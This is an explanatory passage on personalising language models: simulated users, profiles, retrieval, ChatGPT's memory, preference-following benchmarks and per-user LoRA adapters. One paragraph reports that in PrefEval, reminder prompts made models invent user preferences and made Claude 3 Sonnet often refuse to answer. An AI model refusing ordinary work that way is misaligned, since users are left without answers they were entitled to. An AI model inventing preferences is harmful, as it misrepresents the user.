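Real judgements are expensive to collect, so many researchers simulate users with software. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for P-SOUPS (2023). A language model answered instructions in opposing styles that varied in expertise, length and tone, and GPT-4 then simulated users' judgements according to preset style preferences. Each of the three dimensions has two options, so there are eight possible users, although Dong and colleagues' statistics cover six.

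PersonalLLM builds its users from reward models. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, took 10,402 open-ended prompts, collected eight answers to each from leading models of the time, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a weighted mixture of the ten:

$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w^i_b \, RM_b(x,y)$$

Here *RM*ᵦ is one of the reward models and *w*ᵦⁱ is the weight user *i* gives it. Drawing new weights creates a new user, who can judge all 83,216 answers at once. The researchers also choose how much users differ. One setting makes each user's preferences nearly match those of a single reward model, while another gives all users a similar blend of the models.

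PersonaMem-v2 simulates conversation histories. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to invent 1,000 users with more than 20,000 preferences between them, and to write chats that mostly reveal these preferences indirectly. Each of the 5,000 test questions has four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the user. About 30 per cent of the generated questions passed the quality checks. A successor, PersonaMem-v3 (2026), adds recommendations and tasks such as replying to direct messages.

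| Dataset | Users | Amount of data | Pairs with any disagreement | Users' match with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people | Median of 19 comparisons each | – | – |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | Median of 67 comparisons each | – | – |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 busiest annotators | 179,000 pairs in the dataset | 49% | 81–87% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 53,000 pairs in the dataset | 100% | 51–59% |
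| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated, in Dong and colleagues' version | 333,000 pairs in the dataset | 87% | 33–93% |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 1,000 simulated | About 20 preferences and 5 test questions each | – | – |

Synthetic users like those in P-SOUPS overstate disagreement because their designers gave them opposite preferences. On 98 per cent of the answer pairs in P-SOUPS, at least 30 per cent of users disagree with the majority. Real users might all prefer the clearer of two answers, regardless of length, but a simulated user with a preset preference for short answers has no such reason to agree with the others.

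These datasets overstate how consistent users are, because a fixed rule or formula, such as a reward model, gives the same result every time. Dong and colleagues therefore assign both P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM a consistency of 1. In PersonaMem-v2, preferences change only where the script includes an update, and Jiang and colleagues filtered out contradictions. Combining perfect consistency with P-SOUPS's weak majority gives a gap of 41 to 49 points between a shared predictor and a perfect personal one, far more than the 18 in the worked example. A method that does well on P-SOUPS has therefore had an unusually easy signal to learn.

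Role-playing has the opposite problem, because it produces users who agree too much. Zollo and colleagues also gave a reward model 500 written descriptions of people and had it score answers as each of them. One answer won a majority of these users' votes on close to 90 per cent of prompts, compared with about half for users built from weighted mixtures. Synthetic users can therefore disagree too much or too little, depending on how researchers make them. Zollo and colleagues offer their own users as a testing ground for new methods and do not claim that these users closely resemble people.

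### How well simulated users match real ones

PRISM-X gives the most direct evidence, because it paired real participants with simulated versions of themselves. Kirk, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's demographic details, written instructions and description of their values. GPT-4o then ranked four models, in one test after reading the person's real conversations with them and in another after holding its own.

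Averaged over all participants, the simulated rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or higher. They were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite model 40 per cent of the time after reading the real conversations and 32 per cent after holding its own conversations, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. A developer could use such a simulation to see which model is more popular overall, but not to check whether an answer suits a particular user.

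Some of the errors came from the order in which models were listed rather than from preferences. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best in 45 per cent of trials and the one listed last in 7 per cent, although the order was random. The human figures were 24 and 29 per cent. Simulated users also wrote more polished messages, agreed with the assistant more readily and often repeated phrases from their profiles. They preferred safe topics such as remote work, while real people also raised abortion and immigration. The simulated users' messages were also much more alike from one user to the next than real people's, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing.

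These results apply to GPT-4o, now an old model, with a fairly simple prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues point to newer simulators trained on real behaviour, which may do better. Until someone tests these simulators against individual people in the same way, results from simulated users need confirmation with real ones.

### Serving a new user

When a nurse first uses the system, it has no record of his reactions to its answers. The developer can ask him questions, use data from similar users, or have the system give him the same answers as everyone else.

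Asking users to compare two answers works best when users disagree about which is better, since a pair that everyone judges alike reveals nothing about the individual. It also works better when the system has little to learn about each user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) treats each person's reward as a mixture of shared reward functions, so a new user's comparisons only have to determine the mixture's weights. With simulated users, five comparisons per user were enough to beat a standard reward model. In a test with real users, personalised responses won 67 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4o's default answers.

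Five questions may be too few for real people, who are less consistent than simulated users. If each choice reflects a settled preference with probability 0.947, as in the worked example, there is a 24 per cent chance that at least one of five answers is misleading. More questions would help, but a new user may not want to answer them before getting any benefit.

Borrowing supplements a user's data with other people's. The simplest version finds the existing user whose choices are most similar and applies that person's reward model. Dong and colleagues tried this on PersonalLLM and found it only slightly better than a shared reward model. Group preference optimisation, which trains a small network on many users to predict a person's preferences from a few examples, worked far better. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, it performed nearly as well as reward models trained on that user's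 complete data. However, these users were again simulated, and even 30 comparisons is more than the median PRISM participant supplied.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns a good starting point from other users' comparisons. Like the factorisation method, it gives each user a set of weights over shared reward functions. During training, the system adjusts a common set of starting weights using a few of one user's comparisons, then tests the adjusted weights on the rest of that user's comparisons. It repeats this for many users, changing the starting weights and the shared functions so that later adjustments work better. Users whose preferences the system predicts badly count for more in training, so that the starting point doesn't suit only the majority.

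Staying general is the sensible default when there is too little evidence. In the worked example, the shared predictor matches 60 per cent of settled preferences on the contested pairs. A personal guess is worth using only if it does better than that, and copying the tastes of the wrong group could lower the match to 40 per cent. For the insulin question, the assistant could give the nurse a medium-length answer and ask whether he would like it shorter.

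## Giving the model a user's information in its prompt

The quickest way to use information about the nurse is to put it in the prompt before his question. One copy of the model can then serve every user, and any correction to that information takes effect with his next message. The developer still has to choose what to include, which can range from a sentence the nurse writes himself to a memory that software rewrites in the background.

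### Standing instructions and written profiles

A standing instruction is text that a user writes once and the system adds to every conversation. ChatGPT has a setting for this called custom instructions. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes it from memory because users write the guidance themselves. The nurse might write, "I'm a ward nurse. Answer in at most two sentences." The system doesn't have to infer anything from his behaviour, and he can change the wording whenever he likes. But the instruction applies to every request, and he is unlikely to foresee all the exceptions. For example, two sentences may be too few if he asks for a letter to his manager about swapping a shift.

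A language model can save a user the work of describing himself by condensing his past conversations into a short profile, which the system adds to the prompt. PAG (2023) writes these summaries in advance, so the user doesn't have to wait for one when he asks a question. A summary can lose useful detail, however. For a user who works on a hospital ward, "prefers short answers" may fairly summarise fifty conversations there but omit the evening when he asked for full explanations before a training day. Some methods therefore train the summariser to keep the details that later answers need, and leave the model that writes the answers unchanged.

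A profile can also have too little effect on the answer. A method called CoS (2024) runs the model with and without the profile, compares the two sets of token probabilities and amplifies the difference. A simple way to do this is to give each possible next token *w* a probability proportional to

$$P(w \mid \text{profile}) \left(\frac{P(w \mid \text{profile})}{P(w \mid \text{no profile})}\right)^{\lambda}$$

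where λ sets the strength. Suppose the model has written one sentence about insulin. Without the nurse's profile it would stop there with probability 0.2, and with the profile 0.4. Setting λ to 1 raises this to 0.64. The developer can adjust λ without any training, but a high value also amplifies side effects of the profile, such as a tendency to mention patients in every answer.

The profile can also be a few vectors instead of words. A small network computes these vectors, called a soft prompt, from the nurse's history, and the model receives them along with the question. Liu and colleagues note that soft prompts are compact and can capture nuances that a summary would lose. However, the developer needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't give. The nurse also can't read the vectors to check whether they are right.

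### Retrieving what bears on the question

A fixed profile is the same for every question. Retrieval instead searches the user's past texts, conversations or notes and adds only the best matches to the prompt. One common method, BM25, scores a text by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Another uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector **q** and the stored text's vector **d**:

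$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

The stored texts can be the user's own writing, as in LaMP, or examples of what the user prefers. A preference example might contain an earlier question, the answer the user chose and the one they rejected. The model can infer the user's preferences from a few of these examples by in-context learning.

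Suppose the system has stored four notes about him, and on 9 June he asks, "How does insulin lower blood sugar?" The similarities here are invented but typical of such a search.

| Stored note | Date written | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Is preparing to teach new staff about insulin and wants full explanations | 20 April | 0.71 |
| Works as a nurse on a surgical ward | 3 March | 0.38 |
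| Wants answers of at most two sentences during a shift | 9 March | 0.15 |
| Is vegetarian | 2 May | 0.12 |

If the system retrieves the two closest notes, the prompt will contain his job and the teaching session on insulin, and he will get a long answer when he is between patients. The session was in May, so that note is out of date. The note he needs is about the length of answers, and it ranks low because it doesn't mention insulin.

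The developer can fix this by including notes about how to answer in every prompt, whatever the question. The system still selects facts by their similarity to the question, and it rewrites those that have expired, so the first note becomes "Taught new staff about insulin on 12 May". The prompt then starts with the developer's general instructions and the date, and continues, "The user works as a nurse on a surgical ward. During a shift he wants answers of at most two sentences." His question comes last. The model can now give him the one-sentence answer. The prompt still doesn't include whether he is on shift, so the short answer is a guess, though he can easily ask for more.

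Another solution is to train the search. Liu and colleagues describe two methods, ROPG and PEARL, that train the retriever on how much each retrieved text improves the model's output, rather than how closely the text resembles the question. Such a retriever could learn that a note about length is useful for almost any question. But it needs a measure of good output to learn from, which for the nurse again means records of his reactions.

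### Memory across conversations: ChatGPT's "dreaming"

The teaching note went out of date because nobody rewrote it, a job that a memory system takes over. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the company's approach has changed since it launched saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote these memories during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and missed much of what users mentioned in passing. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on past chats without such cues. On 4 June 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, OpenAI announced a new architecture built on that process.

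Besides past chats, the memory can draw on saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. A few questions about drug rounds may be enough to show that the nurse works on a ward, even if he never says so.

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT's new memory system writes a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, whereas the old one kept a list of facts. The new system also updates the profile as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. Combining notes can also expose contradictions. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the old list might contain both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I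 sprained my ankle", with nothing to connect them.

ChatGPT searches a user's history for personal context when this is likely to improve the answer, rather than for every response. It may also use that context to word a web search, for example by adding a dietary requirement to a search for restaurants.

OpenAI's announcement and help page don't show how this text is formatted in the prompt. The prompt assembled for the nurse shows the general principle, but ChatGPT may arrange its prompt differently.

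Users can view the main points of the system's memory on a summary page, where they can also correct them or give instructions about which topics to raise. A list called Sources may also appear under a reply, showing past chats, files or emails that contributed to it. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details and that Sources may not show everything that shaped a response.

**How the user deletes it.** Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the original source in place. To remove a fact fully, the nurse has to delete the saved memory, the chat in which he mentioned it and any file that contains it, and disconnect any app that holds it. Deleting only the chat may leave the saved memory in place. This was already the case in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved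 memories for up to 30 days. The nurse can also use a temporary chat, which doesn't create or update memories, and choose beforehand whether it can read existing ones.

Automatic rewriting is a drawback for people who want exact control. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user asks for a way to pin individual memories so that the system can't rewrite or merge them. The nurse might have the same complaint if "never more than two sentences" turned into "likes concise answers". A custom instruction is safer for a rule like that.

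Another problem is that his job may lead him to paste in text about patients. OpenAI turns the new memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. An administrator can allow it, but the contract that covers patient data under US law doesn't extend to this feature, so OpenAI tells healthcare staff not to enter patient data when using it.

OpenAI tested the three generations on recalling facts about a user, following preferences and allowing for the passage of time. The figures below are the company's own, as reported by The Decoder and Arora (2026) in *ChatGPT can now remember better*.

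| OpenAI's internal test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Allowing for time | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The gains are large, but OpenAI wrote the tests and ran them on its own product. If it also changed the underlying model between versions, the memory system may not account for the whole improvement. Even in these tests, the newest version fails more than a quarter of those on preferences. It does better at recalling facts than at following preferences, which suggests that finding a fact about a user is easier than using it in an answer.

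Google and Apple also draw on data from outside the conversation. Kumari reports in *AI memory explained* that Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can use Gmail, Google Photos, Search history and YouTube, and that users decide which services to connect. Apple's assistant searches messages, emails and photos, on the device where possible. These sources give an assistant plenty of facts from the first day, such as where and when the nurse is flying. They contain much less about how he reacts to explanations, so they give it little help in deciding how long an answer about insulin should be.

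Kumari also cites Sriram Subramanya, who runs a software company, as saying that users of most of these products can rarely verify that a deletion has reached every layer of the system, even when the product shows them a list of stored facts.

### What training contributes

Even when a prompt contains all the user information a model needs, that information can fail to change the model's answer. Instruction tuning trains a model to use the system message as guidance, but if nearly all the training examples have the same system message, or none, the model gets little training in adapting its answers to different ones.

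Training on varied system messages can teach a model to use a user's profile. The developer pairs the same question with descriptions of many different users and writes a suitable answer for each. A question about insulin, for example, might get a one-sentence answer when the profile describes a nurse and a detailed one when it describes a student. Because only the profiles differ, the model has to use them to fit both examples. In 2024, Lee and colleagues trained a model called Janus on varied system messages.

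A model also needs to apply information from much earlier in a conversation. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to do this. They first collected the model's answers to an easy version of the task, in which the user's preference came directly before the question and an extra sentence reminded the model to consider it. They then inserted up to ten unrelated exchanges between the preference and the question, and trained the model to give the same answers. On topics not seen in training, and without the reminder, the trained model followed preferences better than the original model did with retrieval.

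Training with ten exchanges in between also helped the model in conversations of 70 exchanges, and it helped far more than training with fewer. The trained model placed more weight on the part of the prompt containing the preference, which may explain the improvement.

Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for each response, not an example answer for every history. Memory-R1 (2026) uses it to teach models to manage memories and use them. But a model rewarded simply for using its memory might learn to mention the nurse's job in every reply. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses this by training a reward model on people's judgements of responses, so that it learns whether a memory should influence the reply and, if so, how.

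### How well models follow earlier preferences

Zhao and colleagues also built PrefEval, a test of whether a model acts on something the user said earlier. It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question, with each preference expressed in three forms, from a direct statement to a hint in a longer conversation. A generic answer to the question would probably go against the preference. For example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Between the two, the researchers inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real conversations with chatbots. Another language model judged the answers, and a manual check of 200 judgements found errors in 5 per cent.

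Without any help, most of the models followed fewer than 10 per cent of preferences after ten exchanges, or about 3,000 tokens. The researchers then added a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences. These are the results for three of the strongest models of the time on questions about restaurants:

| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
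|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder helps distinguish failing to find the preference from failing to use it. After ten exchanges, Gemini could find and apply the preference when reminded, but usually didn't otherwise. After 300, the reminder no longer helped, so the model probably could no longer find the preference in the long text. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, could still find the preference after 300 exchanges but rarely used it without a reminder.

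All these models date from 2024, so their scores are now of historical interest. The scores also overstate how often a user would have noticed a problem, because many generic answers happen to fit the user in everyday use.

Surprisingly, the model tested followed a user's first preference more often when the user stated others later in the conversation, even on different topics. Zhao and colleagues suspect that stating several preferences draws the model's attention to all of them.

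A newer test includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users with 1,300 preferences. They varied whether users stated a preference outright or revealed it only through experiences they mentioned over several conversations. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, fit with it and general quality.

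GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini did much better than the other models at writing suitable answers, but their scores still fell as preferences became less explicit and the history grew longer. At the same total length of 142,000 tokens, models did worse when most of the unrelated text came after the preference than when it was spread through the history. At that length, a simple reminder helped the GPT-5 models about as much as retrieval did and cost less, but at 247,000 tokens retrieval worked best.

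Models also had trouble extending a preference to a new subject. Someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for ethical reasons may also want cruelty-free cleaning products, but the models often failed to make that connection without a reminder. Such guesses are risky, though, because the user never stated the second preference.

The format of a test also affects scores. Guo and colleagues found that models scored well above chance when they chose among four answers, but closer to chance when they judged whether a single answer was suitable. With four answers, a model can sometimes pick the one that differs from the rest without knowing the user's preference. High multiple-choice scores on memory tests therefore don't show that a model would write a suitable answer by itself. The study used synthetic users and each result came from a single run, so the general trends are more reliable than small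 differences between models.

Newer models have not solved the problem either. On *PersonaMem-v3*, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, got 53.7 per cent right, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.4 per cent when given the user's full history. *MemoryCD* (2026) found that even the strongest models it tested produced output far from what a person preferred when given that person's complete history.

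### Finding the cause of a bad answer

When the nurse gets an unsuitable answer, the fault may lie in the stored notes, the search or the model. The developer can usually tell which by reading the assembled prompt.

| Failure | What the user notices | What the developer finds | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale fact | Advice for a finished project or a former address | A note that was once true, often without a date | Date the notes, rewrite expired ones and let the user correct them |
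| Irrelevant retrieval | Personal details that have nothing to do with the question | A note that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it | Set a minimum similarity, train the retriever or allow it to return nothing |
| Missed retrieval | A generic answer | No sign of the relevant note in the prompt | Always include notes about how to answer |
| Ignored preference | A generic answer, or one that acknowledges the preference and then breaks it | The right note in the prompt | Add a reminder, move the note nearer the question or train the model |
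| Context cost | Slow replies or a low usage limit | A very long prompt, most of it unrelated | Summarise or retrieve instead of including the full history |

A model may give a generic answer because the search didn't retrieve the user's preference or because the model ignored it. A better model helps only if the preference is in the prompt; otherwise, the search has to improve. Reminding the model to consider the user's preferences is a simple remedy when it ignores them, but has side effects. In PrefEval, reminders and similar prompts made models more likely to invent preferences, and Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer because it couldn't find the preference it was supposed to consider.

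Irrelevant retrieval is easy to overlook because many tests don't check for it. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) explains that the usual memory benchmarks measure whether a system can find and apply relevant information. A system that mentions the nurse's vegetarian diet in an answer about insulin could still score well. Newer tests such as OP-Bench and *PairPref* (2026) also check whether a system leaves its memory out of an answer when it should.

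Whether it is worth including a user's full history in the prompt depends on the model. In PersonaMem-v3, the full history took about 416,000 tokens per question, compared with a few thousand for a compact memory. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the compact memory improved the answers and cut the average time per question from 29.0 to 15.1 seconds. GPT-5.5 was more accurate with the full history and slightly faster, averaging 22.4 seconds compared with 24.4 for the compact memory. A developer using GPT-5.5 would get better answers from the full history, but would pay for about a hundred times as many tokens.

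## Training separate weights for each user

A profile takes up space in every prompt and may still have no effect on the answer. A developer can instead train the model on the nurse's data, so that his prompts don't need a profile. A full copy of a model with 7 billion weights would take up 14 GB per user at 16 bits per weight, so most methods freeze the model and train only a small addition to it.

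### Low-rank adaptation and its storage cost

A language model consists mostly of large matrices, each of which multiplies one vector to produce another. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves such a matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

$$h = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)\,x$$

In a model the size of Llama-2-7B, *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, *A* is 8 × 4,096 and *B* is 4,096 × 8. *A* reduces the input to eight numbers and *B* expands them to 4,096 again, so the adapter can change the output in only eight directions, which are learned during training. *B* usually starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

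Together the two thin matrices have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights. Developers often adapt two matrices in each layer, the query and value matrices, which affect what the model takes from earlier tokens. With 32 layers, the total is

$$65{,}536 \times 2 \times 32 = 4{,}194{,}304$$

or about 4.2 million weights per user, 0.06 per cent of the model. At 16 bits per weight the nurse's adapter takes up 8.4 MB, and adapters for a million users take up 8.4 TB. A few ordinary disks can hold that. Training is harder to scale, because the computation still runs through the whole frozen model. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 but the memory needed by a factor of only three.

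If a model serves one person, the developer can add *BA* to *W* beforehand, so the adapter causes no delay. Doing this for a million people would require a million copies of the model, so a shared server keeps the adapters separate and does a small extra multiplication for each user.

### One adapter per user

The most direct design is to train a separate adapter for each user. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* calls this OPPU, for "one PEFT per user", where PEFT means parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The developer first trains Llama-2-7B on other people's data to do the task, such as replying with a single tag for a film. They then freeze that model and train a rank-8 adapter in two or three passes over one user's history.

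The experiments used seven LaMP tasks, which ask a model to predict users' own outputs, and the 100 users with the longest histories for each task. Those histories averaged from 56 tagged films to 960 product reviews. Training 100 adapters one after another took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on a server with three graphics processors, or roughly 7 seconds to 7 minutes each. Five of the seven tasks show the pattern:

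| Task and measure | No personal data | One retrieved item | Adapter | Adapter and one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tagging, accuracy | 47.8% | 58.7% | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Product rating, average error in stars | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.196 |
| Scholarly title, ROUGE-1 | 0.476 | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.522 |
| News headline, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

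The adapter improved every task, but retrieval was better for tweets and equally good for headlines. Retrieving more items also narrowed the gap, and with four items, retrieval alone tagged 62.2 per cent of films correctly. The rating test had only 112 reviews, so when the adapter reduced the average error from 0.223 to 0.179 stars, the total error fell by about five stars, from 25 to 20.

Adapters have a clearer advantage when nothing in the history resembles the new question. In one experiment, the researchers kept only the 100 past items least similar to the question. Retrieval then scored 0.475 on scholarly titles, about the same as using no personal data, while the adapter scored 0.493. An adapter can learn habits found throughout the nurse's notes, such as his abbreviations, even if no single note is relevant to the question.

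### Assembling an adapter from other people's

OPPU trains each adapter from scratch, although many users have similar habits. In *Personalized Pieces*, Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024) build a new user's adapter from parts of existing ones. Their method, Per-Pcs, sorts users into 50 groups by their histories and trains an OPPU adapter for the most active user in each group who agrees to share. It then splits these adapters into pieces, each a pair of *B* and *A* matrices from one place in the model. Each piece also gets a gate, a vector trained for about 50 further steps to match the inputs for which the piece is useful.

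When a new nurse arrives, the system runs his history through the model and compares the model's internal vectors with the gates. In each layer it selects the best-matching pieces and gives each sharer *s* a weight *w*ₛ:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{s} w_s B_s A_s$$

Per-Pcs needs no training for a new user and stores only the list of pieces and their weights. Tan, Liu and Jiang estimate that OPPU needs about 20 minutes on one graphics processor to learn a user's product ratings, and 17 MB of storage (4.2 million weights at 32 bits each). Per-Pcs used about a seventh of the time and a thirty-eighth of the storage.

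On the classification tasks it reached 99.3 per cent of OPPU's performance on average. It did worse at film tagging, with 41.0 per cent correct against OPPU's 46.3, and retrieving a single film did as well without any adapter. For product ratings, both methods had an average error of 0.262 stars, compared with 0.645 without personal data. It also still performed well when sharers contributed only a fifth of their pieces, so they could keep the rest private.

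Much of a "personal" adapter is common to many people, which helps explain why borrowing works. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, took 32 directions, under 1 per cent of those available, from one group of users' adapters. These accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of the changes in other users' adapters, by a measure based on squared size.

### A user vector for a frozen model

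Persona-Plug gives the model a vector that represents the user, a kind of soft prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. As *CARD* (2026) describes it, an encoder first turns each text in the nurse's history into a vector. When he asks a question, the system averages these vectors with weights that depend on the question, and a small network converts the average into an input that the language model receives before his words. The user vector therefore changes from one question to the next, as *Personality Latents* (2026) notes.

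Training adjusts the question encoder, the small network and a vector of general instructions shared by all users, using many users' histories and ordinary next-token loss. A new user then needs no training. The system only has to encode their past texts, and it can do this once and store the result. *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs* (2024) introduced the method and found that it outperformed earlier personalisation methods on LaMP.

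One vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 8 KB, about a thousandth of the size of the LoRA adapter. Persona-Plug saves less space than that because it needs a vector for every past text to weight them differently each time. *Personality Latents* instead trains a single vector for each person directly. This requires some optimisation for each new user, but several language models can use the same vector through separate adapters.

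### Generating the adapter from a profile

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one to produce a user's LoRA adapter without training the adapter on that user's data. Their method, Profile-to-PEFT, starts with a written summary of the user's history and a few past items relevant to the current question. A frozen encoder turns this text into a vector. The hypernetwork takes this vector and a code for each position in the model, and outputs the *A* and *B* matrices for that position.

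To train the hypernetwork, the developer uses it to generate an adapter from a user's earlier history, attaches the adapter to the model and measures how well the model predicts that user's later outputs. The developer then uses the error to adjust the hypernetwork, and repeats the process over many users. In one study, this training took about seven and a half hours. Generating an adapter for each new user then took 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds to train an OPPU adapter, so the hypernetwork took less time in total beyond roughly 1,450 users.

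The variety of users in training mattered more than their number. When Tan, Zhang and colleagues drew training users from 50 groups instead of 10, the classification score for unfamiliar kinds of user rose from about 0.51 to 0.56, whereas adding more users made little difference. To test whether the profiles helped, they shuffled them, which cut classification accuracy from 58.1 to 53.5 per cent, about the same as an adapter shared by all users. But a version with random user profiles scored 57.0 per cent, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on having the right person's profile.

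Generated adapters are attractive for phones, which have enough memory to run a small model but generally not to train one. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, reuse the phone's language model as the encoder. They tested the method on two small Gemma models from Google, with different people in the training and test sets. For product reviews and Reddit posts, it improved ROUGE-1 over a single shared adapter for more than three-quarters of users in almost every setting. No method helped much with scholarly titles.

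A hypernetwork can only draw on the kinds of people it has trained on, so Augenstein and colleagues expect it to serve an unusual user badly. They suggest that little besides training on that person's own data would help much. Tan, Zhang and colleagues found mixed results for users chosen for being unlike the training population. Individually trained adapters predicted these users' product ratings better, with an average error of 0.198 stars against 0.258 for generated adapters, but generated adapters did better on average at the classification and writing tasks.

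### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

Retrieval is much simpler than training weights for each user, so training is worthwhile only if it works better than retrieval or improves results when combined with it. *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) tested both methods on LaMP. Compared with a model given no personal data, retrieval improved results by 14.9 per cent on average, per-user fine-tuning by 1.1 per cent, and the two together by 16.0 per cent. Fine-tuning helped more when a user had more data, which may explain why OPPU did so much better in its own experiments, where every user had an unusually long history.

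The later study of Profile-to-PEFT included more alternatives and a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are averages over three classification tasks and six writing tasks:

| Method | Accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Accuracy, unusual users | ROUGE-1, unusual users | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 50.5% | 0.287 | 53.2% | 0.294 | 32 ms |
| Two retrieved items | 50.7% | 0.301 | 53.4% | 0.319 | 45 ms |
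| Written profile | 56.5% | 0.312 | 56.2% | 0.329 | 67 ms |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5% | 0.310 | 57.5% | 0.334 | 462 ms |
| One adapter for everyone | 52.2% | 0.295 | 53.6% | 0.295 | 31 ms |
| OPPU | 56.8% | 0.301 | 52.8% | 0.305 | 36 ms |
| Generated adapter | 58.0% | 0.322 | 58.1% | 0.326 | 40 ms |

Here a written profile did about as well as OPPU for typical users and better for unusual ones. Generated adapters were the most accurate, but they beat putting the full history in the prompt by only about half a percentage point. Their main advantage over that method is speed, since each question took less than a tenth of the time.

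Both studies mostly measured how well a model writes as the user would. Each adapter also served a single task, but the nurse will ask the same assistant about insulin, his rota and his holiday.

For most users, a written profile with retrieval is the sensible place to start. It takes fewer resources to set up, and the user can correct it by editing a sentence. The developer has to train or generate a new adapter after each correction and whenever the underlying model changes. A personal adapter makes more sense for someone with a long history who repeats the same kind of task, and retrieval can still supply relevant facts.

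### The conflict with instruction tuning

The nurse's handover notes contain no instructions or answers to questions. For histories like this, OPPU trains the adapter to predict the next token of the user's texts, as in base model training. This loss doesn't reward answering questions, so after enough training on notes, the model might reply to the insulin question with clipped phrases about a patient's blood sugar, or write another note.

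Tweet paraphrasing may be an example of this. The user histories contain tweets but no requests to paraphrase, and in Tan, Zhang and colleagues' experiment OPPU had a ROUGE score of 0.353, below the unadapted model's 0.376. On a task of writing longer posts about a given topic, OPPU scored 0.208 and the unadapted model 0.283. An adapter shared by all users also scored below the unadapted model on that task, at 0.248, so part of the loss came from fine-tuning on such posts rather than from fitting one person. ROUGE doesn't measure instruction following directly, so these scores are only weak evidence of the cause.

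A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so training it on the nurse's notes can't damage that ability, but the notes can't teach it either. OPPU solves this for one task with a shared stage that first trains the model on other users' examples. For a general assistant, it makes more sense to start from an instruction-tuned model, as Augenstein and colleagues did. *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) likewise ran its LaMP tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The developer then has to protect what instruction tuning taught the model.

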